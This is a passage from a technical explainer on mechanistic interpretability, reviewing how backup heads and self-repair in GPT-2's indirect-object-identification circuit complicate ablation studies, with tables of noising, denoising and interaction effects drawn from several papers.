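should be small, where ∖ means "without". In the earlier example of two identical circuits running in parallel, let C be the one that the researcher found and let K be all of C. Nothing is left of the proposed circuit, while the model still performs the task with the other one, so the score is large. The 13-head circuit fails for a similar reason. Without its name movers it has no heads for copying the answer, but the model has others.

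The 26 heads have too many subsets to test them all, so Wang and colleagues selected some in three ways. They drew ten sets at random, removed each functional group in turn, and ran a greedy search that built up K one head at a time. Random sets and whole groups produced small scores for the 26-head circuit and much larger ones for the 13-head circuit, which supports including the backups. The greedy search found sets with scores of up to 3.09 for the 26-head circuit, or 87% of the model's logit difference, and similarly large scores for the 13-head circuit.

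The 26-head circuit is incomplete, and the reason is unclear. The sets found by greedy search mix heads from different groups. One contains two name movers, two induction heads and a previous token head. Wang and colleagues could not interpret these sets and left them for future work. They describe the search as maximising the incompleteness score, but their printed algorithm instead picks, from ten randomly drawn heads, the one whose removal most changes the circuit's own performance. If they ran it as printed, a search that directly maximised the incompleteness score could find sets with higher scores.

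### Testing for unnecessary heads

A circuit is minimal, in their sense, if every head in it matters under some condition. For each head v, there must be a set K of other heads in the circuit for which the minimality score

|F(C ∖ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C ∖ K)|

is large. This is the size of v's incremental effect when K and all the heads outside the circuit are already ablated. Allowing K to contain the name movers gives a backup head a chance to show its effect.

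Wang and colleagues chose K by hand, usually taking the other heads in v's group. These are some of their results:

| Head removed | Already removed from the circuit | Logit difference before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 (name mover) | Nothing | 2.62 | 2.26 |
| L10H0 (name mover) | L9H9 | 2.26 | 1.91 |
| L9H6 (name mover) | L9H9, L10H0 | 1.91 | 2.11 |
| L5H5 (induction) | The other three induction heads | 2.12 | 0.97 |
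| L11H2 (backup) | All name movers and four other backups | 1.37 | 0.95 |
| L9H0 (backup) | All other name movers, backups and negative heads | 0.45 | 0.41 |

Every head changed the logit difference by at least 1% of the model's original value, though L9H0 and L11H9 barely did, at 0.04 each. The score is based only on the size of the change, not its direction, so L9H6 meets the threshold even though removing it at that stage improves performance.

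The full results also include a sequence of cumulative knockouts. Removing the three name movers lowers the circuit's logit difference by 0.51, from 2.62 to 2.11. Then removing six of the backups lowers it by another 1.30, to 0.81. In this order, the backups account for more than twice as much of the drop as the name movers, but each head's score depends on which heads were removed before it.

Removing the name movers also reduces the logit difference more in the circuit (19%) than in the full model (5%). In the circuit experiment, the experimenters fixed all heads outside the circuit at their average outputs, so those heads couldn't compensate. This suggests that some of the full model's compensation comes from heads outside the circuit. The comparison is rough, because the 19% is measured from a logit difference of 2.62 for the whole circuit, whereas the faithfulness gap implies 3.10.

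Passing this minimality test is fairly easy, since one suitable K is enough and the researcher may choose it after seeing the results. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) uses a stricter test. It removes one connection from the otherwise intact circuit and compares the effect with that of removing a connection from a randomly added path, which is presumably irrelevant. The IOI circuit failed this test. It also failed a test of whether the circuit and the full model outperform each other equally often, and another of whether the model's performance without the circuit is unrelated to the full model's performance. Part of the disagreement over minimality comes from the definitions, since a connection to a backup head may well look unnecessary while the name movers are in place.

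Definitions based on size create a similar difficulty. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) points out that a circuit can break when any single component is removed yet remain valid when several are removed together. Its strongest notion, cardinal minimality, therefore requires the smallest valid circuit overall. In the IOI results, the 13-head circuit is half the size of the 26-head one and closer to the model's performance, so a search for the smallest faithful circuit would discard all eight backups. To keep them, the search would also have to require that a valid circuit match the model under knockouts.

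Some tasks may have no small circuit. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) applies the same three criteria to how models learn a task from examples in the prompt. A set of 79 heads kept about 60% of the performance margin. The final set has 189 heads and outperforms the intact model. The paper reports populations of heads instead of a minimal set.

### Self-repair beyond the IOI task

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation in a much larger model, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they replaced the output of one attention or MLP layer at the final position with that layer's output on each of 15 other prompts. They measured how much every layer contributed directly to the logit of the model's original top answer before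 and after the replacement.

For most layers and prompts, ablating a layer lowered the top answer's score by less than the layer's direct contribution, even though ablation removes that contribution and may also disrupt later layers. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 caused attention layer 20 to contribute much more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. McGrath and colleagues named this compensation the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. Some late MLP layers that had been lowering the top answer's score also lowered it less after the ablation.

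These effects were strongest at the middle layers, where together they restored about 70% of the lost logit. Compensation was most predictable at layer 23 of 32, where it explained 92% of the variance in the downstream changes. This doesn't mean the model recovered 92% of its performance.

Wang and colleagues suggested that self-repair came from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network and so rewards robustness. Chinchilla self-repairs even though it was trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary, although it could still contribute to self-repair in GPT-2. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training updates occasionally break components and so create a natural form of dropout, but they did not test this.

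Whole layers are large things to remove, and factual prompts are a narrow sample. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, therefore ablated single heads on ordinary text. For most of their models, including GPT-2 small and several from the Pythia family, they used a million tokens. They replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text and calculated

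self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the change in the correct next token's logit and ΔDE is the change in the head's own direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 directly but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Most heads matter on few tokens, so Rushing and Nanda averaged over the 2% of tokens on which each head had the largest direct effect. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied widely. For the same head, compensation could be negligible on one token and exceed the original contribution on another, so that removing the head improved the prediction. Rushing and Nanda conclude that self-repair follows no simple rule, such as later components always restoring 70% of the lost effect. An average interaction between two heads may therefore describe few individual prompts well.

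### How later components compensate

Some of the repair needs no component to take over anything. The final normalisation divides the residual stream by a factor proportional to its overall size. Removing a head usually shrinks the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and all the remaining contributions grow. If S is the factor before ablation and S′ the factor after it, and nothing else changes, then

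Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

If the correct token's logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02, the first term adds 0.30 and the second subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. For one head in Pythia-160M, S/S′ exceeded 1 on about 91% of these high-effect tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation, and all with zero ablation.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They treat the figure as rough because the ratios varied so much that they had to limit each one to between 0 and 100%. Rescaling also matters less for the IOI metric because it multiplies the logit difference, which is only 3.56 in the intact model, so a ratio of 1.02 would add just 0.07. This agrees with Gong and colleagues' earlier finding that most of the backups' growth remained when they held the normalisation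 fixed.

A second mechanism is the release of suppression described earlier, in which later components that had counteracted the removed one do so less. Rushing and Nanda traced some of this to small sets of MLP neurons. In Llama-7B, on over 40% of the tokens where one head mattered most, the neuron that compensated most, out of 11,008 in the last MLP layer, made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect. The neurons differed between prompts. For one Pythia-160M head, no neuron ranked among the top ten compensating neurons on more than 16% of the tokens with the most repair.

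Attention heads can also compensate for removed heads by suppressing less. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied the negative name mover L10H7 on ordinary text. When earlier components predict a word that has already appeared, this head attends to the earlier occurrence and lowers the word's score. After "All's fair in love and", for example, it lowers the score of "love", which makes "war" more likely. In the IOI task, L10H7 suppresses the name movers' prediction of "Mary", so it has less to suppress when they are removed. McDougall and colleagues compared each later head's direct contribution before and after removing the name movers and added up the changes. The two negative heads accounted for 39% of the total.

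The two negative heads also partly compensate for each other. In the minimality results, removing L10H7 alone raises the circuit's logit difference by 0.65, and removing L11H10 alone raises it by 0.51. Removing both raises it by 1.45, 0.29 more than the sum of the two. Copy suppression explains this well. When L10H7 lowers a name's score, L11H10 has less to respond to, so removing L10H7 makes L11H10 suppress more.

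Suppression and backup can produce the same interaction. Suppose that the first component contributes 1, and that the second either cancels 70% of this or replaces 70% of it when the first is gone. The losses under noising are:

| Second component's role | First removed | Second removed | Both removed | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressor | 0.3 | −0.7 | 0.3 | +0.7 |
| Backup | 0.3 | 0 | 1 | +0.7 |

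The effect of removing the first component is the same in both cases, and so is the size of the interaction. The cases differ in the effect of removing the second component alone and in the effect of removing both.

McDougall and colleagues found that the name movers' output makes backup name movers attend less to the names and negative heads attend more to them. Removing the name movers reverses both changes, so the backups copy more and the negative heads suppress less. Removing the part of the name movers' output that directly promotes "Mary" hardly affected most of the backups, so they must respond to some other information, but it is still uncertain what.

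Rushing and Nanda suggest that the backup heads may just be more name movers. On ordinary text, the backups sometimes copy names without any ablation. They also begin to copy names when given the residual stream that the primary name movers read. Under what Rushing and Nanda call the iterative inference hypothesis, an earlier component signals that a name should be copied, the first head able to copy it does so and signals that the copying is done, and later heads that could have copied it then don't. This would explain why a model has backups for ablations that it never encounters in use. But it can't be a general account because, as Rushing and Nanda note, previous token and induction heads don't seem to show self-repair.

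### What the manual search required

Wang and colleagues had to choose which heads to remove together, and they picked the right triple out of all the possible ones because they had already worked out that those three heads did the same job. They also needed a suitable measure of what changed. The direct effect on "Mary" relative to "John" shows the backups clearly, but Gong and colleagues point out that it requires knowing the two competing answers in advance. Finally, Wang and colleagues had to run the sweep again after the knockout and judge which of the changed heads belonged together.

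An automated ranking that patches each head once in the intact model includes none of these steps. Vaidyanathan and colleagues observe that such rankings have since become standard, while hypothesis-guided group knockouts have not, because the knockouts don't scale. McGrath and colleagues came across the Hydra effect while trying to automate repeated ablations. They warn that choosing what to ablate by its total effect distorts the picture of the intact network, because the total effect already includes the compensation.

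Rushing and Nanda are less worried because a few components matter far more than the rest. Even a large underestimate should leave those components near the top of a ranking, and only borderline components are likely to end up on the wrong side of the threshold. This argument is reasonable for primary heads, but it doesn't help with backup heads.

The manual search can also miss backup heads, because it can only find backups for a group that someone thinks to remove. Wang and colleagues describe a second sweep only for the name movers. Their greedy search found sets that mix heads from different groups, which suggests that some of the model's compensation crosses group boundaries.

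## Interactions measured between pairs and groups of heads

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads by removing a group of heads they already understood. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan et al., 2026) studies interactions in the same IOI circuit more generally. It reports how much of a head's measured effect depends on the state of the other heads, for all 26 heads in the circuit on 1,000 prompt pairs.

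### The bypass around every head

The next layers never read a head's output on its own. They read a sum:

stream after the heads = stream before the heads + output of head 0 + … + output of head 11

Patching one head changes one term of this sum. The other terms are the stream as it entered the layer and the outputs of the layer's other heads, and they reach later layers without passing through the patched head. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call these terms the head's bypass. An MLP's bypass is the stream just before it. Every component has a bypass because the architecture carries the stream past every layer.

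The stream entering a layer affects the output both through a head and around it. In a patched run, these two routes carry values from different prompts. Noising combines a corrupted head with a clean bypass, and denoising does the reverse. A variable that takes different values along two routes in this way is called a recanting witness in mediation analysis, the branch of statistics that measures how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable. Statisticians identified it in 2005 as a condition under which the usual formula fails to isolate the effect along one route.

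The effect of changing one term in the residual stream depends on the other terms, because later heads compute their attention weights from the whole stream, MLPs apply a nonlinear function to it, and normalisation divides it by its size. If the later layers were linear, each term would make the same contribution whatever the others were.

### Why noising and denoising disagree

Let Y(bypass, head) be the logit difference when the bypass and the head M each have their clean or corrupted values. The noising effect is

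E(M) = Y(clean, clean) − Y(clean, corrupted)

and the denoising effect is

D(M) = Y(corrupted, clean) − Y(corrupted, corrupted)

Both measure what the head's clean activation adds, the first with a clean bypass and the second with a corrupted one. Subtracting the second from the first gives

J(M) = Y(clean, clean) − Y(clean, corrupted) − Y(corrupted, clean) + Y(corrupted, corrupted)

J(M) has the form of the pairwise interaction between the head and its bypass. So E(M) = D(M) + J(M), where the noising effect E(M) is the denoising effect D(M) plus the head's interaction with the rest of the model, J(M). The identity is exact and requires no assumption about the network.

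The name mover L9H9 has a denoising effect of 2.575 and a noising effect of 0.294, so its interaction is −2.281. The gap between the clean and corrupted runs is about 3.68. Restoring L9H9 alone recovers 2.58 of it, and restoring everything except L9H9 recovers 3.39. These add up to 5.97, more than the gap, because the rest of the model can do most of what L9H9 does.

| Head | Group | Denoising effect | Noising effect | Interaction with the rest |
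|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | 2.575 | 0.294 | −2.281 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −0.473 | −1.558 |
| L10H10 | Backup name mover | 0.481 | 0.113 | −0.368 |
| L7H9 | S-inhibition | 0.197 | 0.991 | +0.794 |
| L5H5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.082 | +1.062 |
| L3H0 | Duplicate token | 0.000 | 0.544 | +0.544 |
| L4H11 | Previous token | 0.001 | 0.451 | +0.451 |
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | −1.249 | +0.365 |

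L9H6's effect even changes sign. Restoring the head in the corrupted run helps, but noising it in the intact model raises the logit difference by 0.473, so the other heads more than make up for its loss.

The induction, duplicate token and previous token heads show the opposite pattern, with almost no denoising effect and a substantial noising effect. These heads help to steer the name movers away from "John" and towards "Mary". Neither name occurs in the corrupted prompt, so restoring the steering signal there cannot make the name movers copy "Mary".

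Vaidyanathan and colleagues describe the denoising effect as the "pure" effect through the head and the interaction as something that noising adds to it. This depends on starting from the corrupted prompt. If the clean prompt is the starting point, the noising effect is the pure one and denoising contains the extra term. L5H5 shows why neither effect should be called the head's true contribution, since its pure effect is 0.020 even though the model loses more than a point of logit difference without it. The paper also calls the noising effect the natural indirect effect, which can confuse readers who know the statistical term. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) points out that the term originally referred to what interpretability researchers call denoising.

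The effects also vary widely across prompts. For 22 of the 26 heads, the standard deviation of the denoising effect is larger than the average effect. The confidence interval for L9H9's noising effect implies a standard deviation of about 0.6, twice the average effect, so noising this head improves the answer on many prompts.

### From one head to a group

For a group C of heads, the paper's second main theorem splits the noising effect into three parts:

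E(C) = sum of D(M) + sum of J(M) + sum of I(T)

The first two sums run over the heads in C, and the third runs over every subset T of two or more heads. The I(T) are the interactions from the Möbius expansion given earlier, which Vaidyanathan and colleagues call cross-interactions. Replacing each single noising effect in that expansion with D(M) + J(M) gives the theorem. Measuring every head in both directions determines the first two sums but not the third.

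The signs of J and I have opposite meanings because J starts from the corrupted run and I starts from the clean run. A negative J suggests that the rest of the model can do what the head does, whereas two heads that can replace each other have a positive I.

For the 26 circuit heads, the denoising effects add up to 3.51 and the interactions with the rest of the model to 2.15, for a total of 5.66. Ablating all 26 together lowers the logit difference by 4.75. The cross-interactions therefore total −0.91, which is the sum of 67 million terms, some positive and some negative. The 44 head pairs for which the paper reports S-inhibition results alone contribute −3.49 and +2.62, which mostly cancel.

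### Heads that work through one another

Vaidyanathan and colleagues paired each of the four S-inhibition heads with each of the nine duplicate token, induction and previous token heads. All 36 pairs have a negative interaction, and every 95% confidence interval excludes zero. The strongest interaction, −0.503, is between L8H6 and the induction head L5H5. Ablating L8H6 alone lowers performance by 1.214, but by only 0.711 if L5H5 is already ablated. L5H5's effect likewise falls from 1.082 to 0.579 when L8H6 is already ablated.

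A negative interaction under noising can mean that one head works through the other. This is expected from the original circuit, in which the S-inhibition heads pass on the signal that the other nine produce. But if L5H5 acted only through L8H6, ablating L5H5 after L8H6 would cause no further drop. The remaining drop of 0.579 suggests that L5H5 also uses other routes.

The paper's figures allow a rough test of whether those routes are the other S-inhibition heads. L5H5's interactions with all four S-inhibition heads add up to −1.01, nearly cancelling its single effect of 1.08. For all nine earlier heads, the 36 interactions add up to −3.49 and the single effects to 3.42. If only pair interactions mattered, ablating the four S-inhibition heads would therefore leave the nine earlier heads with almost no net effect, as the circuit diagram implies. The interactions also roughly cancel the single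 effect for eight of the nine heads individually, at 81% to 117% of its size. For the induction head L5H8, the figure is 210%. Either ablating L5H8 improves the answer once the S-inhibition heads are ablated, or interactions among three or more heads offset the excess.

These results alone don't establish that there is a chain, or which direction it runs. Path patching had already provided evidence of both for the IOI circuit.

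All eight pairs of an S-inhibition head and a negative name mover head have positive interactions. The largest is +0.63, between L10H7 and L8H6, the example given earlier, in which L10H7's harm halves without L8H6. The harm from the other negative head, L11H10, also roughly halves without L8H6, from 0.83 to 0.41.

Copy suppression accounts for this. When an S-inhibition head is missing, the name movers attend less to "Mary" and predict it less strongly, so L10H7 has less to suppress. McDougall and colleagues tested the last step by giving the negative heads the name movers' output from a three-name prompt. L10H7 then attended only 0.08 more to "Mary" than to "John", and L11H10 only 0.0006 more.

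The first version of *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, from June 2026, reported these eight interactions as negative and suggested that the two groups of heads oppose each other. The revised version, from November, reports them as positive. The copy suppression account supports the revision, since a negative interaction would mean that L10H7 does more harm when L8H6 is missing.

A different task shows what happens when two mechanisms affect the same pair. In the greater-than task, the date-completion example from above, previous research had described the first four MLPs as a chain in which each relies on those before it, except that MLP 2 does not rely on MLP 1. A chain should produce negative interactions, and four of the six pairs have them:

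| Pair of MLPs | Interaction |
|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.286 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.391 |
| 0 and 3 | −0.361 |
| 1 and 3 | −0.039 |
| 1 and 2 | +0.216 |
| 2 and 3 | +0.134 |

The positive value for MLPs 2 and 3 is surprising because MLP 3 supposedly reads MLP 2's output. Vaidyanathan and colleagues conclude that MLP 2's function overlaps with those of its neighbours, so each matters more when the other is ablated. MLP 3 may still read MLP 2's output, since a single interaction value measures only the balance between dependence and overlap. No one had ablated these MLPs in combination before, so there is no independent result to compare with.

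### What the backups do without the name movers

If the eight backup name movers replace the three primary ones, their effects should grow once the primaries are ablated. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured each backup's interaction with L9H9 alone and with all three name movers as a block. Adding these interactions to the single effects gives the following incremental effects:

| Backup head | Nothing else ablated | L9H9 ablated | All three name movers ablated | Interaction with the rest (J) |
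|---|---|---|---|---|
| L11H2 | −0.359 | −0.351 | +0.237 | +0.002 |
| L10H2 | 0.052 | 0.198 | 0.312 | −0.074 |
| L10H6 | 0.177 | 0.237 | 0.274 | −0.132 |
| L11H9 | 0.045 | 0.062 | 0.111 | +0.015 |
| L9H7 | 0.336 | 0.376 | 0.364 | +0.181 |
| L10H1 | 0.110 | 0.118 | 0.127 | −0.146 |
| L9H0 | −0.024 | −0.038 | −0.015 | −0.100 |
| L10H10 | 0.113 | 0.163 | 0.098 | −0.368 |

L10H2 behaves like a backup head, with its effect rising from 0.05 to 0.31. The effects of L10H1, L9H0 and L10H10 barely change, although all three heads resemble name movers in what they attend to and copy. This is expected for L9H0, which never receives the name movers' output.

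The results for L10H1 and L10H10 don't necessarily contradict Wang and colleagues, who chose the backups by their direct effect on the output. The new figures measure the total effect, including how later heads respond. L10H10 may well copy "Mary" more strongly once the name movers are gone, while the negative head in layer 11 suppresses the extra copying.

L11H2 changes the most. It normally promotes "John" but becomes helpful once the name movers are removed. This fits McDougall and colleagues' finding that backup heads attend less to a name when the name movers have copied it.

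The interaction measured for L11H2 also depends on which heads it is tested with. It is 0.008 with L9H9 alone, too small to distinguish from zero, but 0.596 with the three name movers together. Testing only L9H9, the strongest name mover, with every other head would therefore miss L11H2, the backup that responds most. The paper gives no separate results for L11H2 with L9H6 or L10H0, so testing every pair might still have found it.

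The last column of the table suggests that J, a head's interaction with the rest of the model, is an unreliable way to find backups, although measuring it takes only one patch in each direction. It seems that a backup should have a negative value, but L10H10 has the most negative value of the eight heads and doesn't respond to the loss of the name movers, while L11H2 has a value near zero and responds most. One possible reason is that J also turns negative when later heads compensate for the head in question, so a negative value doesn't distinguish a backup from a head that has backups.

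### Why ablating 26 heads costs more than ablating 144

The strangest result in the paper concerns the circuit as a whole.

| Heads ablated | Loss in logit difference |
|---|---|
| The 26 circuit heads | 4.75 |
| The other 118 heads | 1.44 |
| All 144 heads | 3.68 |

Removing the circuit does more damage (4.75) than removing every head in the model (3.68). Removing only the other 118 heads does 1.44 of damage, so if the two effects were additive, removing both groups would do 6.19. The interaction is therefore 3.68 − 6.19 = −2.51. The other heads help the model when the circuit is intact, but once the circuit is gone, removing them as well reduces the damage by 1.07.

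Only attention heads move information between positions, and the last token is the same in the clean and corrupted prompts. Giving all 144 heads their corrupted outputs therefore makes the final position identical to that of the corrupted run. The corrupted prompt contains neither "Mary" nor "John", so the model should have almost no preference between them, and the loss of 3.68 is roughly its entire original preference for "Mary". A loss of 4.75 then takes the logit difference to about −1, which means that the model prefers "John" without the circuit.

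This makes sense if the other heads still respond to the clean prompt, in which "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once. Any tendency to repeat a frequent or recent name would favour "John", and the 26 missing heads include those that normally counteract it. Ablating the remaining heads removes this tendency and returns the logit difference to about zero. The explanation fits the arithmetic, but confirming it would require finding which of the 118 heads promote "John".

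*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* had already reported a similar result in 2024 for connections instead of heads. In the IOI and greater-than tasks, knocking out the whole model had less effect than knocking out the circuit. The faithfulness of the IOI circuit also rose and fell as the experimenters removed more connections. They attributed this to components such as the negative heads.

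Because the circuit interacts with the other heads, two reasonable measures of its importance disagree. Ablating the circuit lowers the model's preference by 4.75, which is 129% of the original 3.68. Keeping the circuit and ablating everything else preserves 2.24, or 61%. The gap between 4.75 and 2.24 is 2.51, which equals the interaction. Both percentages are valid, and more precise measurement wouldn't bring them together. *Slaying the Hydra* caps the credit for removal at 100% in one of its scores, so a proposed circuit gains nothing if removing it does more damage than removing all the candidate heads.

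### Heads that each ranking misplaces

Ranking all 144 heads by noising effect and keeping the top 26 recovers 19 of the circuit's heads. Ranking them by denoising effect recovers 14. The two rankings fail on different groups:

| Group | Noising ranks | Denoising ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 10, 12, 142 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Backup name movers | 11, 15, 20, 21, 29, 33, 128, 141 | 4, 5, 6, 9, 11, 12, 16, 142 |
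| S-inhibition | 1, 3, 4, 6 | 7, 8, 10, 133 |
| Duplicate token | 5, 14, 16 | 63, 129, 139 |
| Induction | 2, 8, 9, 22 | 19, 32, 52, 59 |
| Previous token | 7, 26 | 62, 123 |
| Negative name movers | 143, 144 | 143, 144 |

Noising ranks the heads that write the answer too low. It places L9H6 near the bottom, while denoising places it second. The heads that prepare the answer rank too low under denoising, including L8H6, which is first under noising. L8H6 has a denoising effect close to zero for the same reason the induction heads do.

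Both rankings put the negative name movers last because both count harmful heads as unimportant. Ranking by absolute effect size would make L10H7 the top head under noising and the second under denoising. L11H2 would rise from 141st to 14th under noising.

These rankings suggest that single patches are less inadequate than the paper's title implies. The top 26 heads from noising and the top 26 from denoising together include 23 of the circuit's 26 heads, and the other three all have large negative effects. A researcher who patched in both directions and checked both ends of the rankings would therefore shortlist every head in the circuit, along with up to 19 heads from outside it, but would not learn which heads replace one another.

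### Whether interactions can guide a search

Vaidyanathan and colleagues propose using the size and sign of interactions to narrow the combinatorial search and to warn researchers when a ranking of single heads is unreliable. They write that measuring interactions does not remove the need for that search.

The negative half of this claim is well supported. Their theorem shows that single effects don't determine a group's joint effect, and in the real case of L11H2, testing one plausible pair reveals no effect while testing the group reveals a large one.

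The positive half has mixed support. Interactions are quite informative about heads that depend on one another. The signs are the same for all 36 pairs of S-inhibition and earlier heads, and for all eight pairs with negative heads, so someone without the labels could probably have grouped many of these heads correctly. The three runs that compare the circuit with the remaining heads are also a useful warning that the circuit doesn't work independently of the rest of the model, and they require no search.

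The guidance is much weaker for backups. Eight circuit heads have negative J, so a researcher could test every subset of them with only 256 runs per prompt. The eight include all three name movers and five backups, but three of those backups barely respond to the loss of the name movers, and L11H2 is not among the eight. The paper's group measurements avoid this problem only because Wang and colleagues had already identified the name movers as a group.

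The IOI circuit is also a favourable case because its heads fall into groups with distinct jobs, which researchers had established by other means before anyone measured the interactions. Vaidyanathan and colleagues acknowledge that when a function is spread across many components, an interaction may mix several relationships and have no clear interpretation. They also didn't compare the efficiency or results of a search guided by interactions with those of an unguided one, so the claim remains a proposal.

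The follow-up paper, *Slaying the Hydra*, searches over sets of heads directly. Its method begins by patching large sets and gradually shrinks them, learning which heads to include. This gave better results on GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B than training the same method on single heads throughout, which is evidence that sets contain useful information. However, the complete method with default settings hardly improved on a plain ranking by signed noising effect. Averaged over five tasks in each of the three models, the scores, out of a maximum of 1, were:

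| Measure | Set search, default settings | Single-head noising, signed |
|---|---|---|
| Damage to the task when the circuit is removed | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Performance with only the circuit left | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Damage to the task minus damage to other tasks | 0.48 | 0.47 |

Choosing the best settings separately for each task raised the last score to 0.54, and on Llama-3.1-8B the default settings outperformed single-head noising. On GPT-2 small, where the backups are best documented, the two methods differed by no more than a few hundredths in nearly every comparison.

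One possible reason, given the structure of the IOI circuit, is that an experimenter can disable the task without finding the backups. Ablating the S-inhibition and induction heads, which noising already ranks near the top, deprives the name movers, and probably many of the backups, of the information they need to choose "Mary". A ranking can therefore be good enough for switching a behaviour off and still be a poor guide to which heads produce it.

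## Testing every subset of ten heads

With only a few heads, an experimenter can test every combination instead of searching. Aghilar and colleagues, in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, did this for ten heads of the IOI circuit: the three name movers, the four S-inhibition heads, and one head each from the induction, duplicate token and previous token groups. For each of the 1,024 subsets, they left the heads in the subset unchanged and mean-ablated the rest of the ten, using averages from sentences with three unrelated names. They measured the logit difference on five separate draws of 30 prompts, and the whole experiment took about 21 minutes on one CPU.

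The other 134 heads in GPT-2 small apparently kept their normal outputs. The paper's wording could also mean that the experimenters ablated every head outside the subset, but then keeping only L8H6 would have the same effect here as in the paper's larger analysis of 26 heads, and the two effects are 0.467 and 0.017. The backup and negative name movers, none of which are among the ten, were therefore active in every run and could respond to each ablation.

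### Three scores for each head

Let C be a set of heads that keep their normal outputs, and let Y(C) be the logit difference when the rest of the ten are ablated. (In the earlier formulas, Y listed the patched heads instead.) The gain from also keeping head h is

G(h | C) = Y(C ∪ {h}) − Y(C)

Each head has 512 possible contexts C, one for every subset of the other nine. Its standalone gain is G(h | ∅), the gain from keeping it when the other nine are ablated. The three scores are

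unique = smallest gain

redundant = standalone gain − smallest gain

synergistic = largest gain − standalone gain

The name mover L10H0 has a standalone gain of −0.235, so keeping only this head makes the answer slightly worse than ablating all ten. Its gain is −0.245 in the worst context and 0.783 in the best. Its unique score is therefore −0.245, its redundant score is −0.235 + 0.245 = 0.010, and its synergistic score is 0.783 + 0.235 = 1.018.

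| Head | Group | Smallest gain (unique) | Standalone gain | Largest gain | Redundant | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | −0.271 | −0.052 | 0.534 | 0.219 | 0.586 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | −1.214 | 0.153 | 0.191 | 1.368 | 0.038 |
| L10H0 | Name mover | −0.245 | −0.235 | 0.783 | 0.010 | 1.018 |
| L7H3 | S-inhibition | 0.135 | 0.222 | 0.652 | 0.087 | 0.430 |
| L7H9 | S-inhibition | 0.366 | 0.457 | 1.130 | 0.091 | 0.673 |
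| L8H6 | S-inhibition | 0.320 | 0.467 | 1.815 | 0.147 | 1.348 |
| L8H10 | S-inhibition | 0.274 | 0.422 | 1.270 | 0.148 | 0.848 |
| L5H5 | Induction | 0.222 | 0.369 | 1.508 | 0.148 | 1.139 |
| L3H0 | Duplicate token | 0.156 | 0.320 | 1.116 | 0.164 | 0.796 |
| L4H11 | Previous token | −0.041 | −0.020 | 0.441 | 0.021 | 0.461 |

The scores come from *Assessing high-order effects in feature importance via predictability decomposition* (Ontivero-Ortega, Faes and colleagues, 2024), which applied them to the input variables of a regression and fitted a new model for each set of variables. Aghilar and colleagues keep the network fixed, so their scores describe what the trained network uses, not what a new one could learn from the same inputs.

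The definitions of the scores don't fully justify their names. A substitute can reduce a head's gain to zero, but substitution alone can't make the gain negative. L9H6 has a standalone gain of 0.153, so substitution explains at most 0.153 of its redundant score of 1.368. The remaining 1.214 is harm, because keeping L9H6 lowers the logit difference by that amount in at least one context. The paper attributes the negative gain to L9H6's role as a backup, although Wang and colleagues class it as a primary name mover, and so does the paper in its own table.

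A head's redundant and synergistic scores also come from different contexts. In *Between Hi-Fi and MMI*, Van Santen, Rosseel and Marinazzo (2026) analyse the same scores for statistical information instead of logit differences. They warn that the two scores usually involve different partners and so aren't parts of one decomposition, and they recommend reporting the partners with the scores. The ten-head results omit the contexts that produced each extreme, so they show that L10H0 gains 0.783 in its best context but not which heads that context includes.

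### An effect that needs three inputs

The paper's case against pairwise scores is based on a theorem about the three-input XOR function, which outputs 1 if an odd number of its input bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the bits are random and the experimenter replaces any missing bit with a fresh random one. The expected output is then 1/2 unless all three original bits are present, because replacing even one makes 0 and 1 equally likely.

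Restoring one or two bits therefore has no effect, and each pair's interaction is 1/2 − 1/2 − 1/2 + 1/2 = 0. The whole effect is in the three-way term, which is +1/2 when the true output is 1 and −1/2 when it is 0.

The theorem divides game theorists' indices of pairwise interaction into two kinds. Some, such as Faith-SHAP, give each pair a value of zero, so a reader who looks only at pairs misses the interaction. Others, such as the Shapley interaction index, average a pair's interaction over contexts. The interaction is 0 when the third bit is missing and ±1/2 when it is present, so the average is ±1/4. This suggests that each pair interacts on its own, but two bits do nothing without the third. The three scores from the previous section, measured as the reduction in squared error, are 0 for unique, 0 for redundant and 1/2 for synergistic.

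The theorem is much narrower than the paper's title. Aghilar and colleagues acknowledge that it proves an exact failure for this function, not a universal impossibility. Their argument extends to cases where all single and pair terms are zero and only terms for three or more inputs remain. Even then, the indices that produce the zeros also give the triple a value, which contains the whole effect. The Shapley-Taylor index is listed in the theorem among those that return zero, but if it is computed only up to pairs, its values must add up to the full ±1/2, so each pair gets ±1/6. The theorem shows that pairwise scores are not enough, which also follows from the three-way term in the Möbius expansion, but it doesn't rule out describing interactions with single numbers if every subset has one.

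The three scores also lose information. Unlike the Möbius terms, they can't distinguish a two-way interaction from a three-way one, because an XOR of only two bits gives the same 0, 0 and 1/2 for each input.

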